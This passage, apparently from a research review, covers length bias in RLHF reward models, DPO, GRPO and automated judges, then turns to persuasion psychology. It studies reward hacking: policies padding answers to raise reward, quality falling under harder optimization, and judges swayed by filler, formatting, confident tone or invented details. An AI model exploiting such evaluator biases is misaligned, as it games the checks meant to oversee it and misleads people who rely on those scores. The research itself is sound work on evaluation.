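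This supports the rival view that longer answers win because they contain more. Judges preferred the answers produced by training on a length reward to even longer ones, presumably because of their content. The experiment shows that a learned reward model added little beyond what a length target and a KL penalty could achieve, but it doesn't show that the gain is only length.

The win rates also come from simulated raters rather than people. The 12 raters were built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have length biases of their own. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes trying to improve a model's visual reasoning by directly rewarding longer responses. The responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same. This is not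 a replication, because the tasks and models differ, but it is a reason to doubt that the win rates above would carry over to correctness.

### Does the reward model exaggerate what raters prefer?

Some of the apparently large exaggeration between a 55.7% skew in the labels and a correlation of 0.72 in the scores arises only because the scores leave out the noise in raters' choices. Those choices vary for many reasons, while a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Length completely determines the scores of the crude reward model described earlier, but that model does not exaggerate the raters' preference for length, because its 0.2-point gap correctly predicts their 55-to-45 split.

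Stiennon and colleagues ran a fairer test by comparing raters and reward models on the same pairs of Reddit post summaries. The larger of their two reward models exaggerated the raters' preference for length much less than the WebGPT numbers suggest. When both summaries came from the larger SFT model, raters chose the longer one 56.9% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 60.3% of the time. For summaries from the RLHF model, the figures were 55.8% and 59.8%. For a smaller SFT model, they were nearly equal, at 54.4% and 54.3%.

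The same researchers also had raters improve summaries with small edits. Other raters then compared each edited summary with the original, without knowing which was which.

| How often each favored the edited summary | Edit made it shorter | Edit made it longer |
|---|---|---|
| Other raters | 76.2% | 88.6% |
| Smaller reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% |
| Larger reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% |

Raters favored the longer edits by 12 points more than the shorter ones, perhaps because adding a missing fact is a clearer improvement than cutting a phrase. For both reward models, the difference was 23 points. Noise cannot explain this, because a reward model that accurately predicted the majority view would favor the shorter edits more often than a single rater does, and these models favored them less often. They may have been bad at detecting what a cut improves, such as the removal of a false statement.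 Whatever the reason, training against these reward models would discourage good cuts more than the raters would have.

In other human-labeled data, whether reward rises or falls with length depends on what the labelers were asked to judge. *Loose lips sink ships* found a strong positive correlation when a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data scored 4,000 answers from an SFT model. But when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data alone, the correlation was about −0.3, and PPO with that reward did not lengthen the answers. Short answers tend to score higher on harmlessness because refusals are short and often harmless.

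A reward model's preference for long text therefore depends on the labels it is trained on. If raters had fallen back on length whenever they were pressed for time, longer answers should have gained something on harmlessness too, but they did not. Raters may have had less need of a fallback there because a refusal is quick to recognize.

WebGPT's reward model could learn a preference for length only because the raters' choices contained one, and balancing those choices removed the correlation with length. The labels alone are not enough to determine why the raters preferred longer answers.

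### Gains that survived a length control

The summarization experiments also contain the best early evidence against the claim that RLHF improves little besides length, and this evidence comes from human judges. Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, and their models learned to write closer to that limit. To correct for this, they added a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as LMSYS later did for Chatbot Arena. The term is the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, so it is zero when the lengths are equal.

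At equal length, the RLHF models' win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, and the larger model still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over the SFT model of the same size. The other two-thirds remained, compared with 2% on WebGPT. However, the two-thirds is based on raters' choices and the 2% on reward scores, and a model can raise its score mostly through length while raters prefer it for other reasons.

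The conditions were also unusually favorable. The narrow range of lengths left little room for outputs to get longer. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The final dataset had almost 65,000 comparisons, more than three times as many as WebGPT's.

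Harder optimization might have reduced the gain that remained after accounting for length. In a separate experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained against an earlier reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties. Raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, even as the reward model's predicted preference kept rising. The researchers describe the summaries from an extreme run as clearly long and low in quality. The share of the gain that comes from length therefore depends partly on how far training goes.

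A length correction can also remove credit that an answer deserves. Raters gave the first three sentences of news articles an average quality score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries, which were about a third shorter. A regression estimated that the three sentences would have scored 5.68 if they had been as short as the summaries, so about four-fifths of their lead was associated with length. The researchers then examined the 20 cases, out of 143, with the largest leads. In 13 of them, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it introduced information that was not in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters' judgments were reasonable.

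*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports on RLHF training of Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO, a newer algorithm than PPO. The average answer length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark scored by an automated judge, doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a reward that discounts length, the average stayed nearly the same, at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Longer answers cannot account for that 15.6-point gain, though the judge may favor other superficial features.

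### Longer answers without a separate reward model

If reward models exaggerate length, removing them might help. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It uses the usual loss for fitting a reward model but replaces the score with

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

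where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The score of an answer, its implicit reward, is high if training has made that answer more likely than it was for the SFT model. Making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones therefore fits the reward and trains the model in a single step.

Answers grow longer even when the preference data is only slightly skewed toward length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small model on two such datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of the data. On the dialogue data, almost all of that growth came in the first tenth of the first pass through the data.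 Singhal and colleagues found smaller increases on their own datasets, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Preferred answers that are 5% to 8% longer do not obviously explain a doubling in output length, so a small skew in the data can grow without a separate reward model. DPO still trains on the raters' choices, so they could be the original source of the skew.

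Park and colleagues also checked whether the implicit reward favored length. It had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but on new answers written by the trained model, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward. Testing a reward only on the pairs it learned from could therefore miss this bias.

Part of that second result may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. The reward is a sum of one term per token, and on text the trained model writes, those terms are positive on average because the model tends to choose tokens that training has made more likely. Longer answers therefore tend to get a larger total, whether or not the model learned to favor length. The doubling in answer length is better evidence because it does not depend on this calculation. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues more generally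 that the DPO objective is sensitive to length, and reports that a corrected version shortens answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

### Longer answers without a rater

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the result, so training doesn't need human raters or a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and for the right format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models on these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Average response length still rose throughout training, so growing length alone doesn't show that evaluators lacked time to check the answers.

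Most of this extra text is reasoning that comes before the final answer. It can help a model reach the right result, so it is not comparable to padding in an answer meant for a reader. But some of the growth has nothing to do with better reasoning, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They traced it to a detail of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average:

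$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Training makes the tokens of answer $i$ more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also divides by the answer's length, so each token is weighted by $A_i/|y_i|$, where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the answer.

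If two of four answers are right, the right ones have $A_i = 1$ and the wrong ones have $A_i = -1$. Each token in a wrong answer then gets a weight of −0.01 if the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Because long wrong answers are penalized less per token, the model drifts toward longer answers when it is wrong. Among right answers, training favors short ones, since each of their tokens gets a larger positive weight.

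Liu and colleagues removed the division and trained a small model on competition mathematics. Responses still grew as the reward rose but no longer kept growing after progress slowed, and wrong answers were much shorter than under standard GRPO. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces much of the growth to training on incorrect responses. A small test in *R²PO* (2026) fits this account. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown slightly, from 281 tokens to 295, while right ones stayed at 212.

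Liu and colleagues examined five open-source versions of PPO and found the same division by length in all of them, including the one in TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used. Some of the growth in answer length in Singhal and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from the software and not from the reward. But the software cannot explain all of it, and the reward evidently matters a great deal. With the length-balanced reward model, PPO on Stack shortened the average answer from 203 tokens to 148, and automated judges preferred the result to ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The harmlessness reward did not lengthen answers either.

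Checkable rewards do not always lengthen responses. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the same model on the same data with two algorithms. Its responses grew longer under GRPO but shorter under a related algorithm, GSPO. GSPO shortened responses when the model was trained on a set of visual problems, but lengthened them when the researchers added mathematics problems that need more complex reasoning. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), two of five GRPO runs with one model ended with answers averaging only 652 and 831 tokens, although training allowed up to 10,240.

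Training can lengthen the same model's output more on some tasks than on others. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes rule-based training of a reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring an answer. The model's output grew most on reasoning problems, where its accuracy also improved greatly. Its output barely grew on ordinary chat and became slightly shorter on safety questions.

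## Length preference in current reward models and automated judges

Most of the reward models described so far date from 2023 or earlier. Developers have since curated their preference data to stop reward models from favoring longer answers by default. In at least one kind of test, several newer reward models have the opposite bias and score a correct answer lower when it is wordier. Automated judges have also changed, but less uniformly.

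### Correct answers that lose points for being wordy

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Math suits this test because a solution can become much longer while its answer stays the same. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. Llama then rewrote the correct solutions with more explanation and context, which raised their average length to 477 words.

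The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The two columns should match if wordiness makes no difference.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

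DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, does no better than chance when the two solutions have similar lengths, so its 83.7% must come almost entirely from the extra text. The researchers lengthened only correct solutions. DeBERTa would presumably choose lengthened incorrect solutions about as often, but the test didn't include any.

The four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordy answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. They hold that length should make no difference between equally correct answers, so that extra words alone cannot make a correct solution lose to a wrong one, but they accept that scores may be related to length in general.

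The newer models may instead find it harder to recognize a correct solution when it is spread over 477 words, which matters for the idea that evaluators rely on cues when checking is hard. A further experiment helps distinguish this explanation from a penalty on wordiness. The researchers found the direction in each model's internal activations that separates wordy correct solutions from concise ones, and deleted that component before the model computed its score. Accuracy on wordy solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Deleting information about wordiness should not help a model that only has trouble processing long text, so most of the loss in these two models looks like a penalty. Skywork-Llama-8B barely improved, from 67.7% to 69.8%, so its loss may have another cause.

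### Higher scores for longer answers on other tasks

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025, *PiKa*) used the reward model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B to help build the PiKa dataset, a set of difficult synthetic questions and answers on subjects such as medicine, engineering and history. They had the model score five candidate answers to each question, then checked 5,000 of the questions for length bias. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. Chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters and rejected ones 4,969, a difference of 7.5%. The longest of the five candidates was chosen 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if length made no difference.

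Yin and colleagues conclude that length does not dominate the reward model's choices, and their numbers support this. But a mild preference for length can still have consequences. Park and colleagues found that answers doubled in length after DPO on data in which the preferred answers were only 5% to 8% longer.

Scores also rise with length on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mixes safety, reasoning and chat. Fein and colleagues report correlations of 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, between 0.30 and 0.47 for the other newer models, and 0.61 for DeBERTa. The same model can give longer answers higher scores on average and still mark down a correct math solution for being wordy, because an expert-level question often needs a long answer, while a grade-school problem needs only a few steps. Length correlation and length bias therefore have opposite signs here.

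The RewardBench 2 figures also combine answers to different questions, and some questions need longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the absolute value of the correlation between length and score averaged only about 0.10. Singhal and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with a similar method in 2023. The prompts and answers differ between the studies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that current reward models depend much less on length than earlier ones.

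Reward models still respond strongly to another superficial cue, a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer in multiple-choice tests, the share of comparisons in which it beat an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already low, and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the newer models. Hedged answers may well be wrong more often in ordinary data, so tone can carry some information. But in these tests the hedge often made a correct answer lose to a wrong one, so correcting reward models for length has not stopped them from relying on presentation.

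### Filler and truncation tests for automated judges

Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that early automated judges favored long answers more than people did, as cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). A few sentences of instruction could exploit this preference. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, a prompt asking for a richly detailed, relevant and logical response raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The same prompt raised Llama 3 70B's win rate from 34.3% to 56.5%. The detailed answers may have been better, so these win rates don't measure how much of the gain was bias.

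Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separates a taste for length from a taste for completeness with two kinds of pairs:

- **Filler pairs.** A model expands a short answer with elaboration but no new facts. There are 50 such pairs, with average lengths of 64 and 178 words.
- **Truncation pairs.** A program cuts a full answer of about 485 words down to about 40% of its length, at the end of a sentence. There are 25 such pairs.

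On the filler pairs, the score is

$$b = P(\text{judge picks the longer answer}) - P(\text{judge picks the shorter answer})$$

A judge that always chooses the longer answer scores +1, and one that always declares a tie scores 0. The truncation score is the share of truncation pairs in which the judge picks the complete answer.

The truncation and filler tests need to be used together. A judge that scores only length and a judge that scores only completeness will both pass the truncation test, because the longer answer is also more complete. The filler test distinguishes them, since only the length judge should prefer the padded answer. But a judge could also score low on the filler test because it prefers any short answer or cannot tell the two answers apart. The truncation test catches both problems, because a judge that prefers short answers would pick the cut version, and one that cannot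 tell the answers apart would choose at random.

| Judge | Filler score | Truncation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges recognize a complete answer, but three also reward filler. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only one with a noticeable lean toward the shorter answer, and its perfect truncation score rules out a simple preference for short answers. A lean of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one in 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the larger scores of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

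The filler is a weakness of the test. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the model's "expanded" version was shorter than the original. Soumik counted whichever answer was longer, so in those pairs the longer answer was not the padded one. Elaboration can also help a reader without adding facts, for example by explaining a step. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) uses a stricter padding prompt, which specifies sentences that are relevant but redundant.

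Formatting had a larger effect than filler on most of these judges. Soumik gave them the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, with headers, bullets and bold text. On the same scale from −1 to +1, four of the five favored Markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o favored it by 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what most readers prefer.

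### When padding counts against an answer

Other recent tests differ on how much length still matters. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) examined 21 automated judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, and measured a verbosity bias of at most 0.010. It concludes that judges have become substantially less sensitive to verbosity over two generations of models, but warns that the result comes from one rubric and one way of measuring length.

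The difference from Soumik's results may partly come from the pairs. Ordinary benchmark answers differ in quality, which often decides the verdict, while filler pairs are meant to differ in little besides length. *AudioJudge* (2025) used pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every audio model it tested preferred the longer answer. This preference barely changed the judges' ranking of models, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and no particular model benefited. Length bias can therefore affect close comparisons while barely changing a leaderboard. Close comparisons matter more in training, where a reward may be used to compare several similar answers to one prompt.

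Lukassen and colleagues tested newer judges in October 2026, using 500 science and math questions. Each question had two correct and complete answers, one clearer and more coherent than the other. They built on the CALM benchmark, which pads only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding passes that test easily, so Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer.

All five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged padded answers less favorably. Padding the better answer changed each model's verdicts more often than resending the same prompt did, by over 5 percentage points. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers. The researchers instructed every judge to ignore length, so the newer models didn't follow the instructions either, unless they marked padded answers down for something other than length.

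Choosing the other answer over the padded one may have been correct. The padded answer was originally better only because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so it may no longer have deserved to win. Preferring a wrong math solution to a correct but wordy one is stronger evidence of a fault, because a wrong solution is still wrong however clear it is.

### Judges that prefer detail to checking the image

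Vision-language models process images as well as text, so removing the image can test whether a judge uses the evidence it needs to check an answer. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had such models compare pairs of answers to questions about images, with and without the images. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with human choices 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across the six models tested this way on two benchmarks, the image never raised agreement by more than about four percentage points.

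The judges favored the more informative answer instead, the one with more explanation, facts, context or examples. In one case, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in an image. One answer correctly stated that the name was not visible, while the other gave an invented name and described it as inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although when the researchers asked the same model directly, it recognized that the image did not show the name.

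To measure this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer:

$$\text{informativeness bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative answer preferred}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative answer preferred}}$$

As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of the pairs where they preferred the more informative answer but in only 26.3% of the others, an informativeness bias of 59.0 points. Its agreement rate was 32.9 points higher when people chose the longer answer than when they chose the shorter one.

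Length explains only part of the preference for detail. When the researchers kept only pairs of nearly equal length, GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so about three-quarters remained. The four models tested this way still had biases of 26.0 to 45.5 points across the two benchmarks. An apparent preference for length may therefore often be a preference for detail, whether or not the detail is true.

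The measure treats the human choices as correct, and it can be high even for a sensible judge that is bad at finding errors. On the first benchmark, people preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose that answer without looking at the images would agree with people about 68% of the time. None of the eight models did better under the standard procedure, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.6%. A judge that relies on detail does well on average but badly on pairs where the more detailed answer is wrong.

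Removing the image made the bias worse, by up to 18.6 points. This comes closer to testing the time explanation than a correlation does, because the researchers changed only whether the judge could check the answer. When the judges couldn't check, they relied more on features of the text. But the bias was already large when the image was available, so being unable to check cannot fully explain it.

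### Does more computation reduce the bias?

Many reward models and automated judges have favored longer or more detailed answers, even though they are not under time pressure. They may have inherited this preference from human labels, or learned to use length as a shortcut because it helped predict those labels. They may also use too little computation to check answers, which would be the closest equivalent to a human rater being rushed.

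The reward models are evidence against the idea that having little computation is enough to cause a preference for length. All five models that Fein and colleagues tested read an answer and produce a score without writing out reasoning. One favored wordy solutions, and four gave them lower scores, including a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The newer models' training data seems to explain this reversal better, although the models also differ in other ways. This explanation is consistent with models either inheriting a length preference or learning length as a shortcut, since both depend on the labels.

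Quick judgments may still increase reliance on other cues. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass. The newer language models take about six times as long, mostly because they write an explanation first. Two of the decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built from the language model Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer, it changed 6 of 100 verdicts by Qwen3.8-27B, 26 by Perplexity Decider and 27 by Clef, beyond the changes expected by chance. The difference could come from the missing explanation, the extra training or the different form of the request, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

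Only three of the eight decision models showed a bias when the better answer was padded, compared with all five of the newer language models. Lukassen and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which one decision model, Jev, did not prefer the longer of two answers. A judge that writes nothing before deciding can evidently be less sensitive to padding than one that explains its verdict.

Irrelevant cues generally had more effect when the decision models were less confident. Across most of the tests, these cues reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. This pattern would be expected if evaluators rely on cues when the content leaves them undecided. However, an emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts, as did an invented citation on the better answer.

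Soumik found that asking judges to reason step by step did not reduce their preference for length, as it should have if too little reasoning were the cause. With a step-by-step prompt, the filler score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 for GPT-4o, from −0.12 to +0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4, from +0.24 to +0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from +0.44 to +0.46 for Llama 3.3 70B. It stayed at +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 50 pairs, most of these changes are too small to interpret, but GPT-4o's is substantial. A longer procedure that added a scoring rubric and asked the judge to assess each pair in both orders also raised four of the five scores.

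The extra reasoning did raise Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has superficial appeal, and it weakened the model's preference for Markdown. Soumik suggests that more elaborate prompts may lead a judge to treat the longer answer as more thorough. A judge that goes through an answer point by point could give credit for each additional sentence even if it adds nothing.

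Using computation to check facts worked better. Zou and colleagues had the judge first correct both answers against the image and merge them into one reference, then compare each original answer with that reference. This roughly doubled the time per judgment, from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds in their timing test. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. Its informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points, and its length bias fell from 32.9 to 20.3.

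Other extra steps helped less. When GPT-4o wrote a caption of the image before judging, its agreement with people was 65.8%, slightly lower than without the caption. When it answered the question itself and used that answer as the reference, its length bias fell further, to 16.9 points, but agreement dropped to 65.1% because it began to reject true details that its own answer left out. The correction step avoided this by checking the details in the candidates' answers. Even with this step, GPT-4o agreed with people in only 45.3% of the pairs where they preferred the less informative answer.

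## Why a rater short of time would rely on length

Automated judges relied more on how detailed an answer looked when they could not see the image they needed to check it. Psychologists had found similar behavior in people decades earlier, in experiments on persuasion. In a typical experiment, people read an argument for a policy and researchers measure how much their opinions change. Raters also have to decide how much to trust a text, but they compare two texts and often have no prior opinion to defend.

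### Reading the arguments or using a rule

*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) distinguishes two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, readers work through the arguments and consider whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they skip most of that work and apply a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right", to something easy to notice. Because rules save effort but are less reliable, Chaiken expected people to read systematically when a correct judgment matters to them and to use rules when it doesn't.

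In a later account of the theory, Chaiken and Ledgerwood add that people need enough knowledge and time to read carefully, as well as the motivation. Heuristic processing depends much less on knowledge or time. A rater might judge by length because they don't care about the result, don't know the subject or don't have the time, and the labels could look the same in each case.

In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator argued for either a trimester system or sleeping much less than eight hours a night. The administrator gave either six arguments or two, and had just praised or insulted undergraduates. To vary how much the students cared, Chaiken led some to expect to discuss the same topic at a later session and others to expect to discuss a different one. The analysis covered 183 students.

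Students who expected to discuss the topic changed their opinions by about 3.0 points on a 15-point scale after six arguments and 1.3 points after two. The other students changed theirs by 2.3 points after six arguments and 1.5 after two, a difference that could be due to chance. They responded to the speaker instead, shifting 2.6 points for a likable administrator and 1.2 for an unlikable one.

So the longer message worked best on the careful readers. Chaiken counted the number of arguments as content, since six of them give a careful reader more reasons to agree. In a second experiment, students with little at stake moved 4.7 points after one argument from a likable speaker but only 2.2 after five from an unlikable one. People who don't read carefully may therefore prefer the shorter text if another cue favors it. With chatbot answers, that cue might be formatting or a confident tone.

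The statistical support is weaker than these averages suggest. In the first experiment, the effects of the number of arguments and of likability did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.24 and 0.25). The groups differed more clearly in reading time, which the experimenter secretly recorded. Students who expected to discuss the topic spent longer on the interview. Raters who care more may also take more time, so it is hard to separate the effect of motivation from the effect of time when raters set their own pace.

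### The same arguments in more words

An extra argument adds content as well as length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to varying length alone. They first gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts they believed about environmental preservation and another two minutes to list things they had done that related to it. They then divided the students into low, medium and high knowledge groups by the number of items listed.

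One to two weeks later, each student read an interview with a biology graduate student who was not strongly in favor of preservation. The interviewee gave either three strong arguments, with evidence from credible sources, or three weak ones. Each argument had a long version of about 160 words and a short version of about 71 to 83. The long versions had more detail but essentially the same information, and students in a pretest rated the two versions as similarly strong and equally easy to understand.

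The table gives average opinions after reading, on a 15-point scale where higher numbers mean more agreement with the interviewee. The average before reading was 2.18.

| Reader's knowledge | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among the students who knew least, the long versions moved opinions about 1.5 points further than the short ones. In the other two groups, the difference was 0.2 points or less. The students who knew most responded to the strength of the arguments instead.

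This is close to what the hurry explanation requires, except that the students differed in knowledge rather than in the time they had. But each cell of the table contains only 8 to 14 students, and the test of whether the effect of length differed between the three groups was not significant (p < 0.17). Wood and colleagues also measured knowledge rather than assigning it, and in their pretests people who knew more about the topic cared more about it.

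The students with little knowledge rated the strong messages as considerably more valid than the weak ones, but the strong messages did not change their opinions more. The weak messages changed them more, though that difference could be chance. Across all three groups, students thought the interviewee was more expert after the long version, but in the more knowledgeable groups this hardly changed opinions.

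A rater who habitually relies on length might notice that a longer answer's reasoning is weak and still choose it. Asking raters to score quality separately from their overall preference could reveal this.

Wood and colleagues also suggest that people may learn the rule that length implies strength if the strong messages they have encountered were usually longer and more detailed. The rule would then rest on a real correlation and work for as long as that correlation holds.

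### When more arguments help and when they hurt

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo published the best-known experiment on how the number of arguments affects persuasion in 1984. As Catapano (2023) describes in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, undergraduates read an editorial that gave either three or nine arguments for a campus policy. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the students had either much or little at stake.

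Students with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with much at stake were more persuaded by nine strong arguments than by three, but less persuaded by nine weak arguments than by three. *"Top 10" reasons*, by Weaver, Hock and Garcia, quotes arguments about whether a university should adopt comprehensive exams, taken from Petty and Cacioppo's research. A strong one is that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exams. A specious one is that requiring only graduate students to take the exams is like racial discrimination.

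The weak arguments make this experiment more informative than Chaiken's. Careful readers and readers who only count arguments will both prefer nine strong arguments to three, so their preferences differ only when the arguments are weak. A similar test for raters would lengthen a poor answer with more poor material. Raters who check the answer should then like it less, while those who go by length should like it more.

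*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a later experiment that did not reproduce the effect. It used the same two numbers of arguments, and the more involved students got to vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant effect. The arguments were of moderate quality, so careful readers had little reason to react strongly to getting more of them, but the less involved students should still have preferred nine. The article suggests that the mention of an exam may have made everyone read carefully.

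Adding words can also backfire for reasons other than weak content. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (*Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, 2025) reports that people who give many arguments seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. Their apparent expertise makes the message more persuasive, but their apparent intent offsets most or all of that gain. Either effect can be stronger, depending on whether the audience cares more about expertise or a lack of persuasive intent.

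Catapano describes three experiments from the same line of research. In one, 369 people saw a social media post with three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. Nine arguments made the writer seem more expert but also more biased. They slightly improved opinions of the brand but did not make people more interested in trying it. In another, 969 people read between one and ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all from one reviewer. Most people (84%) expected a reviewer to leave only one, and a second review was enough to make the reviewer seem more expert and more biased.

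Raters may be less suspicious of a chatbot because it usually isn't promoting a restaurant or coffee. On a factual question they probably want expertise above all, so length should help an answer more than it hurts. Raters who have read hundreds of padded answers might react differently. The restaurant experiment also suggests that people judge excess against what is normal, so as chatbots become wordier, answers may have to be longer before raters find them too long.

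A listener can have good reason to distrust extra arguments. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) uses a model of a listener who considers the speaker's wish to persuade to explain why weak evidence for a claim can lower belief in it. In *The lady doth protest too much!* (Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues), people who read unnecessary reasons for an action inferred that the speaker had expected disagreement, but the evidence that this made the reasons less convincing was inconclusive.

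Weaver and colleagues found in four studies that adding mildly strong reasons to strong ones made appeals about smoking, voting and fitness less persuasive. *The paradox of argument strength* similarly reports that a strong argument persuades less when a clearly weak one accompanies it. It explains this as averaging, in which people form one overall impression instead of adding up the arguments. Raters who average would mark an answer down for weak additions if they read far enough to notice them.

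### Is length a special kind of cue?

In *Persuasion by a Single Route* (1999), Kruglanski and Thompson dispute the division of persuasion into two kinds of processing, arguing that cues and arguments both serve as evidence for a conclusion. Kruglanski illustrates this with two inferences of the same form. A reader may infer that a product is worth buying because it has a high ratio of quality to price, or that a position is correct because it has many arguments behind it.

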